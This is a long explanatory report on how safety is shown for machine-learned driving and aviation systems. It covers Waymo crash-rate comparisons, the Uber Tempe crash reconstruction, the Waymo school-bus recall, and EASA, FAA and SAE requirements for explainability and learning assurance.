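Another adjustment raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32 percent of them to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74 percent. The figures for airbags and serious injuries don't include it.

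### What independent analysts found

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 64 of the driverless Waymo crashes to the police, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

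The researchers could have misjudged which crashes to count, but they would have had to miss more than two thirds of the relevant ones for the advantage to disappear. Their results for individual cities are less consistent. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

The main disagreement is over the benchmark. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that the average driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo adjusts the comparison by area, which may not fully correct for this difference if its taxis keep to slower streets within each area.

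The comparison also misses some crashes that a driverless car helps to cause. The Understanding AI article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo car that took a wrong route onto a freeway it wasn't equipped for and stopped in the right lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison would leave this crash out because it counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car, to match the way police count vehicles.

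Such cases seem to be uncommon. One of the journalists reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. The Waymo cars' own mistakes were mostly due to excessive caution, such as stopping in the wrong place.

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates for the other operators. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types for all operators with the mix for human drivers. Its findings on intersection crashes are in the same direction as Waymo's, but this method can't show whether an operator has fewer crashes overall.

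### How many miles before a claim about deaths?

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the national rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Estimates for 2026 are similar, at 0.99 for the first quarter in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) and 1.12 for the first half in the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*.

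By the 3/n bound, a fleet would need

3 / (1.10 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 273 million miles

without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below the national one. Waymo has driven almost exactly that far. But the comparison counts crashes whoever causes them, so a speeding driver who hits a waiting taxi can spoil a clean record. With one death, the distance rises to about 431 million miles, and with two it rises to about 573 million.

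If the taxis' true death rate were a fifth of the national one, in line with the reduction in injury crashes, they would average 1.3 deaths over 573 million miles. They would have an 87 percent chance of two or fewer, which would be enough to support the claim. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it would reach this distance in about a year and a half. If the true rate were only 20 percent below the national one, the fleet would need about 13 billion miles, or about 65 years at the same pace, for an 80 percent chance of showing that the rate was lower.

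These distances are only a guide, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads and is based on people killed, while Waymo counts its vehicles involved in crashes. If the right benchmark for city streets were half the national rate, all the distances would double.

The same record would be far too short to verify the most critical aircraft functions. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, 271 million miles is about 13.6 million hours, less than half a percent of the three billion hours needed to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Waymo can show an improvement over human drivers because people have injury crashes fairly often, whereas an aircraft maker has no such frequent failures to improve on.

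### How much of the gain comes from learned models?

Waymo's cars differ from human-driven ones in many ways besides their neural networks. They have laser scanners, radar and cameras pointing in all directions. They drive in areas Waymo has mapped in advance, and they can get help from remote staff in unusual situations. They also avoid speeding, impairment and distraction, which Waymo lists among the top causes of fatal crashes. If a car could drive using only interpretable models, it could avoid all three just as well.

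Insurance data show that Waymo's better safety record is not just due to its cars being newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison by researchers at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent models, it had 86 and 90 percent fewer.

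Comparing the taxis with sober, attentive drivers would remove much of the effect of good behavior. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in its simulations, but the company can't calculate a crash rate for real drivers like this because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

Even this comparison wouldn't separate the effect of the learned models from that of the sensors and maps. That would take a second fleet with the same equipment but only interpretable models, which doesn't exist. Simulation would be a cheaper test. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo could rerun these simulations with an interpretable object detector in place of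 the neural network and count any additional collisions.

The crash record shows that a ban on unreadable components would have kept a fleet with far fewer injury crashes off the road. This supports Durand and colleagues, but nobody has built an interpretable fleet, so the record doesn't show that one would have been less safe.

### How investigators reconstructed the Tempe crash

Accident investigators look for causes, which crash statistics don't show. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. NTSB investigators obtained a log of how the system had classified her and predicted her path.

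| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the SUV's way |
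| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The system detected Herzberg early enough but repeatedly failed to predict her path. Whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, leaving a single position that could not show she was walking across the road. It then treated her as either stationary or moving along her lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. Uber's design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

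At the braking limits Uber had set, the SUV needed about 42 meters to stop. It was about 46 meters away 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then would have left just enough room. By the time the system predicted that the pedestrian would be in its lane, it was too late to stop within those limits. The software then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. It then sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it wasn't designed to brake hard only to make a crash less severe.

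Other safeguards had failed. The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone, and Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The investigators worked this out from logged outputs and the rules that used them, without reading any network's weights. They also learned that the failure could happen again whenever the classification of an object moving into the car's path kept changing. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, which makes a wrong classification less dangerous even if nobody knows why it happened.

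The log does not show why the system classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, which an engineer would need to know to improve the classifier. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's claim about a single crash, and it would take many more tests to show that the new software recognizes other people pushing bicycles at night.

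The reconstruction was possible because Uber's system was divided into steps with outputs that a person could read. If one network had turned the camera images directly into steering and braking commands, the log would have had no classifications or predicted paths. To support accident investigation, an authority could therefore require readable outputs between components without requiring every component to be interpretable. Xwing's runway detector, which outputs the runway's four corners, would already meet such a rule.

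Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash. Safety drivers could take over when something went wrong, so these trips can't all be counted as ones the system completed safely on its own. Still, repeated driving on the same route had not prepared the system for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In late 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars driving past. Good Morning America reported at least 19 cases since the start of the school year. NHTSA had opened an investigation after a media report of one such incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

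Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

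Engineers found this in October while looking into a rise in such incidents. As in Tempe, they could trace the failure to how one component used another's output. The fix gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo had installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17.

The fault caused no collisions, so it did not appear in the crash statistics. Those statistics also combine all versions of the software, so they provide little evidence about a new release. Waymo now drives about 17 million miles a month. Even if a new version had no serious crashes in its first month, the 3/n upper bound on its serious-crash rate would be about 0.18 per million miles, barely below the human rate of 0.21. Two later recalls also concerned specific conditions that an average can hide. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes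 cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers freeway construction zones.

Showing that the school-bus fix worked has been harder than finding the cause. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district counted at least five violations after Waymo said it had solved the problem. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), citing the NTSB's preliminary findings, describes a violation in Austin on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Because the violation looked the same from outside, investigators needed the record of that exchange to distinguish the assistant's error from the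 earlier problem. Information about the car's neural networks would not have helped.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is weak evidence that the fix worked, because schools are closed for much of the summer and a violation doesn't always lead to a citation. The first violation Waymo identified, in September 2025, didn't lead to one.

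A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars pass illegally. If the share was one in 500 before the fix, about 1,500 encounters in a row without a violation would show with 95 percent confidence that it had fallen. Waymo's cars record their surroundings, so the company could probably count these encounters and publish the share.

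## What aviation regulators require of explanations

Waymo could build its safety record on public roads and answer regulators' questions about faults afterwards, but an aircraft maker needs approval before the first passenger flight. Aviation regulators therefore have to decide in advance what counts as evidence. EASA, the FAA and the British regulator have all published plans or conditions for machine learning, and none restricts aircraft to interpretable models. EASA treats explanations as part of the evidence for a certificate, though, along with extensive evidence about data and testing.

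### EASA allows black boxes under conditions

EASA's 283-page concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), also known as Issue 02, lists objectives that the agency expects applicants to meet. The paper isn't law, but EASA can apply its objectives to a particular aircraft through a certification review item, a document that settles a question the existing rules don't cover.

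The paper calls explainability "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess". A reader could take this for a ban on black boxes, but EASA's framework has four parts, and the last one assumes that some black boxes will stay partly closed:

- The trustworthiness analysis describes the application and assesses its safety, security and ethics. Every applicant has to do all of it.
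- AI assurance covers how the developers prepared the data, trained the model and tested it. It includes explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators.
- Human factors covers how people work with the system, including explanations for pilots and air traffic controllers.
- Safety risk mitigation deals with the risk that remains when an applicant can't open the black box far enough to meet all the other objectives.

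EASA says it aims to open the black box "as much as practicable". For a runway detector, mitigation might mean a runtime monitor and a separate source of guidance, which Durand and colleagues already planned.

The guidance may still push engineers toward readable systems. EASA reports that some applicants have returned to knowledge-based AI, which reasons from facts and rules written by people, because aviation's safety standards are difficult to meet. If those systems perform worse than a neural network would have, the result is the loss that Durand and colleagues warned about, even without a ban. EASA gives no performance figures for these systems.

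A readable knowledge base doesn't exempt an applicant from extra scrutiny either. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's newest draft, explains that a reasoning engine derives conclusions from the knowledge base, so nobody has traced each conclusion in advance. The engineers who maintained TCAS had a similar problem, although they could read each rule individually.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter policy. It told the trade publisher Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions (*Navigating the Runway*). If "understand" means following the computation, this standard would exclude every modern vision network. If tracking the inputs and outputs is enough, a good data recorder would satisfy much of the demand.

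### How learning assurance works

Engineers usually draw the development of aircraft software as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side through tests of larger and larger parts. This doesn't suit a trained model, because its behavior comes from data rather than hand-written code. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of vision systems for aircraft, therefore developed a W-shaped process together.

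The first V covers data and training, and the second covers the finished software. The steps for a runway detector would be roughly as follows.

1. The developers write the requirements and define the operational design domain, such as daylight approaches to 65 listed airports from four nautical miles.
2. They collect and label images, show that the images represent those conditions, and keep the training and test sets separate.
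3. They choose a type of network and train it.
4. At the middle peak of the W, they verify the trained model before anyone installs it. According to Avionics News (2023), it must give the right answer in at least the share of cases that the regulator requires, and that share depends on how critical the function is.
5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. They test the converted model on that computer and then as part of the whole system, and check the results against the original requirements.

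The conversion needs its own tests because it can change the model's outputs. Xwing's system discards detections with confidence below 0.7. If the aircraft's computer stores each weight with fewer digits, the confidence for some image might drop from 0.703 to 0.698. The installed model would then miss a runway that the trained model detected.

EASA defines learning assurance as the planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must also work on data it wasn't trained on (generalization) and cope with disturbances and unusual conditions (robustness). Durand and colleagues' estimate of a failure probability would be useful evidence at step 4 but would not replace the rest of the process.

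*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA's objectives, including DM-08 and LM-16, require applicants to show that their data represent the operational design domain and that their tests cover it without gaps. One method EASA suggests is to divide the domain into boxes and check the amount of data and the model's stability in each.

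With k intervals for each of n conditions, the number of boxes is

kⁿ

Dividing distance and glide slope into ten intervals each gives 100 boxes. Adding six more conditions, such as visibility and the height of the sun, each also divided into ten, gives 100 million. Even if each of Xwing's 35,997 images fell into a different box, they would fill less than 0.04 percent of the boxes. Many combinations would be impossible or very rare, and an applicant could justify leaving those out, but the remaining boxes would still be hard to fill.

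The boxes also cover only the conditions that somebody listed, and EASA demands completeness. Even an engineer who doesn't accept explanations as evidence on their own therefore has a good reason to look for cues inside the model.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA treats the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability in its newest draft. A reviewer who can't link an output to a line of code can at least check that the output occurred under conditions in which the developers showed that the system performs well. This is a weaker guarantee than traceability gives for the hand-written bank limit, because a network can be wrong well inside its approved conditions.

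### Explanations for developers, certifiers and investigators

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, at the right level of detail and at the right time. It groups developers, certifiers, maintenance staff and accident investigators because they all want a detailed view of the system's inner workings. It lists eight purposes of explainability for this group. Making the system trustworthy and supporting certification are general purposes. The table compares the other six with what people could do in earlier cases using tests and accident logs, without examining the model's inner workings.

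| Purpose on EASA's list | What tests and logs can do |
|---|---|
| Establish how inputs cause outputs | Change one part of an image and measure the effect, if someone knows what to change |
| Find the model's limits and help fix it | Search for conditions that cause failures, as in the Xwing tests |
| Reveal unwanted bias in the data or the model | Confirm a suspected cue, but rarely suggest a new one |
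| Identify and explain errors in some areas of the input space | Find the errors, but usually not explain them |
| Analyze the system's behavior in service | Compare recorded outputs with what actually happened |
| Support accident investigations | Reconstruct the sequence of outputs, as after the Tempe crash, but not why a network misclassified something |

An explanation method could help most by revealing unexpected bias and explaining errors. But participants in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues did worst at detecting unexpected cues. EASA's definition also requires explanations to be reliable, so a certifier could reject misleading heat maps like those Clark and colleagues tested.

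EASA also includes data recording under AI assurance, both to monitor the system's safety in service and to support investigations. Valentin and colleagues noted that EASA wants applicants to monitor the system's internal representation of the situation as well as its inputs and outputs. In a runway detector, an input check can flag an image darker than any in the approved domain, and an output check can flag four corners that don't form a plausible runway. A check on the internal representation is meant for cases where the image and output both look normal but the network isn't responding to a runway.

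The internal check is the least proven of these. An authority would need harder tests than the one Valentin and colleagues ran before giving an applicant much credit for it.

### Explanations for pilots and controllers

EASA lists three purposes of explanations for people who use the system during a flight: building trust, anticipating what the system will do and understanding its decisions. How much explanation they need depends partly on who makes the decisions. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI.

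| AI level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0 | The system gathers and analyzes information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision |
| 1 | The system assists a person, who makes the decisions |
| 2 | The system can decide and act, under human oversight |
| 3 | The system operates with little or no human intervention |

These levels are separate from the DAL, and EASA adjusts its objectives to both. A Level 1 system can have a high DAL if a pilot is likely to follow its bad advice into danger, and a Level 3 system that does something harmless can have a low one.

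Explanations for the user matter most at Levels 1 and 2, where someone has to judge the output or decide whether to override it. At the top of Level 3, there is no user to read them. An uncrewed cargo aircraft like Xwing's would probably count as Level 3, with a person supervising from the ground, so most of the demand for explanations would come from certifiers and investigators.

The right explanation also depends on the task. According to AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, PilotEye, a system from Daedalean and the avionics maker Avidyne, scans for hazards such as birds, gliders and parachutes and alerts the pilot. If another aircraft is two nautical miles ahead and closing at 300 knots, the pilot has 24 seconds. She needs to know where to look. She can then check the alert herself, so an account of which pixels influenced it would only take up time.

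A pilot can't check a system's recommendation to divert to another airport by looking out of the window, but she may have several minutes to consider the weather, fuel and runway length behind it. Kairós Aeroespacial is developing a cockpit system that helps crews compare options, and says the system is meant to let them trace its reasoning. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* says the system was a finalist in an EASA competition in September 2026, but reports no test of whether crews made better decisions with it.

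More trust isn't always an improvement. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations and 950 are right. Without explanations, pilots accept 90 percent of the right ones and 50 percent of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 98 percent of the right ones and 80 percent of the wrong ones.

| | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 95 | 25 |
| With explanations | 19 | 40 |

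With explanations, pilots would reject good advice 76 fewer times but accept bad advice 15 more times. If accepting bad advice is more than about five times as harmful as rejecting good advice, the explanations make flying less safe. Surveying pilots about whether they trusted the system more would not reveal this. To measure it, an applicant would have to include wrong recommendations in simulator tests and count how often crews noticed them.

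EASA warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough. The safety driver in Tempe, for example, was watching television when she was supposed to be monitoring the car.

### The limit at level C

For now, EASA restricts what learned components may do more clearly than what kind of model they may use. Under Issue 02, it will initially accept machine-learning components only if their software and hardware are at DAL C or lower, because it has too little experience with its own guidance and lacks accepted ways to meet some of the objectives at levels A and B. For unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in data without being given correct answers, the limit is DAL D.

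In Issue 02, EASA also forbids lowering the level for parts within a machine-learning component on the grounds that they are independent. Engineers may normally develop two independent parts less rigorously than either would need alone, because both must fail before the function does.

This could be a serious problem for Xwing's detector. In their illustrative hazard table, Durand and colleagues assigned level C to a missed runway but classed an erroneous latitude as hazardous, which normally means level B. The detector can contribute to that error by marking the wrong surface. Durand and colleagues would rely on other parts of the aircraft to catch such errors, but under Issue 02 that might not be enough to keep the detector at level C. They would have to persuade EASA that a wrong detection could not by itself lead to a hazardous failure.

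EASA's restriction would also apply to an interpretable model trained from data. A learned list of ten rules would still be machine learning, though reviewers would find it much easier to check. Choosing an interpretable model therefore gives an applicant no direct advantage under the restriction.

### What changed in later drafts

The first issue of the concept paper, in December 2021, covered only systems that assist people. Issue 02 added Level 2 in 2024. It also moved explanations for developers and investigators next to learning assurance, and explanations for users into human factors. This makes it clearer that EASA sees technical explanations as helping to show that the developers built the component properly, and explanations for pilots as part of cockpit design.

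In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper and invited comments until August 12. It adds symbolic AI, Level 3, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It is the last concept paper EASA planned under its current AI roadmap.

The proposed issue partly answers Durand and colleagues' complaint about lost safety improvements. Certification traditionally considers what happens when a system fails and gives no credit for the accidents it prevents. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA now proposes to lower the required assurance level by one step if a system is shown to make operations safer overall. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case.

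If the limit at level C remains, this might allow a learned component in some functions that would otherwise need level B. But the applicant would have to demonstrate the benefit, which Durand and colleagues only asserted. The ACAS X simulations, which counted both the near collisions a system prevented and the ones it caused, would be a good model.

EASA accepts that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods could not. It also maintains that introducing AI must not lower safety expectations. These positions are compatible if credit for a safety benefit depends on measured results, but a generous estimate of that benefit could lead EASA to approve a component whose developers had tested it too little for its risks.

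### From guidance to binding rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) described them as preparation for AI-based assistance and for teams of people and AI. They set general requirements for all areas of aviation, which a second proposal will adapt to particular areas, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to them.

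In answers to Halldale, EASA described explainability as one element of the proposal, along with technical robustness, risk mitigation and human oversight. The proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and does not allow it to keep learning in service. Developers would train an updated model on the ground and introduce it through a documented change process. Operators would also have to set measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations.

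The ban on learning in service makes approval by testing more practical, because the aircraft flies with the same version that the developers tested. The required monitoring adds evidence after certification, although a rare failure may take years of flights to show up.

Part of the pressure for new rules comes from the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These systems must also be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it properly, but the Act doesn't require the model itself to be interpretable.

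These requirements apply to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation law, the Basic Regulation, so that aviation rules incorporate them. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, lists 17 regulations or regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, covering areas from aircraft design to ground handling.

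In May 2026, EU member states confirmed an agreement to amend the AI Act and the Basic Regulation, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The National Law Review reported in July that the amendment had entered into force and had moved the start dates for the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. An aircraft maker's duties will depend mainly on EASA's own rules, which aren't final yet.

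### The United States, Britain and the industry standard

The FAA's 2024 roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods and doesn't give applicants a list of explainability objectives. The agency favors introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and relying on industry standards where possible. It also distinguishes "learned" from "learning" systems, which leads to much the same position as EASA's on training in service.

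In June 2026, the FAA and EASA agreed to bring their approval processes for advanced technologies closer together and to speed up the use of automation in cockpits. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) mentions no common requirement for machine learning or explanations.

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has drawn on EASA's framework, including the part on explainability. The CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* concerns a special condition, which is an additional requirement that an authority can set when its ordinary rules don't cover a new technology. The CAA considers its present rules for small airplanes inadequate for machine learning.

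SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write what may become a counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning. In SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the committee set out what a new standard would need to cover. The planned standard, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, will give guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft equipment that uses machine learning.

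In August 2025, the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation to the FAA. EUROCAE also opened a draft for comments that August. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that the standard was still a draft on October 2, 2026, with a target date of December 31.

EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists several companion reports that the committee is preparing. One assesses human factors, so that report, rather than the main standard, may address many of the questions about explanations for pilots. Another examines what reinforcement learning would require beyond the standard and is due in June 2027.

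### How much explanation is enough?

In a 2021 white paper, Delseny and colleagues left open how far certification needs explainability. EASA cites the paper when discussing who needs explanations, and partly answers the question by including certifiers among those people and listing support for certification as a purpose of explanations. This contradicts Durand and colleagues' view that the certification argument does not need explanations.

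EASA has been less definite about how much explanation is enough. Its 2024 paper says that developers, certifiers and investigators want very detailed information about how the system works internally. Its September 2026 conference paper describes explainability as the information people need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, at a level of detail "fit for the safety and operational context". An applicant could supply much of this information by testing a black box thoroughly and documenting the results.

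The same paper suggests questions that authorities can ask applicants. Those about the model itself cover its data, performance, generalization and robustness. Explanations appear in a question about the human role, alongside alerts, override and training. This summary for other regulators doesn't replace the detailed objectives, but its emphasis is closer to Durand and colleagues' position than the 2024 paper suggests.

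EASA's definition of explainability sets no threshold for how reliable an explanation must be to satisfy a certifier. Until authorities settle this in actual projects, an applicant can't know whether they would give much weight to a reliance score like Valentin and colleagues', or whether they would accept a well-tested list of the network's limitations as sufficient.

### The highest level in application

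Approvals have come more slowly than EASA expected. In October 2024, its AI program manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency's framework would make it possible to certify a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). A year later, AOPA wrote that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. EASA's September 2026 conference paper mentions no approved product either.

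The AI systems likely to be approved first have modest roles. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first approvals to be for systems that warn pilots when an aircraft may run off the end of a runway, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. Daedalean has been seeking EASA and FAA approval for two traffic-detection systems, PilotEye for airplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. According to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025), both are to be certified at level C, which is the highest level that Issue 02 allows.

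Durand and colleagues assigned the same level, Level C, to a missed runway, but the consequences of relying on the two systems differ. PilotEye adds to existing traffic-avoidance equipment and the pilot's own lookout. If EASA approves it, the decision will show how much explanation the agency wants for a network that advises a pilot, but will be much weaker evidence of what it would want for one that helps land an aircraft with nobody on board.
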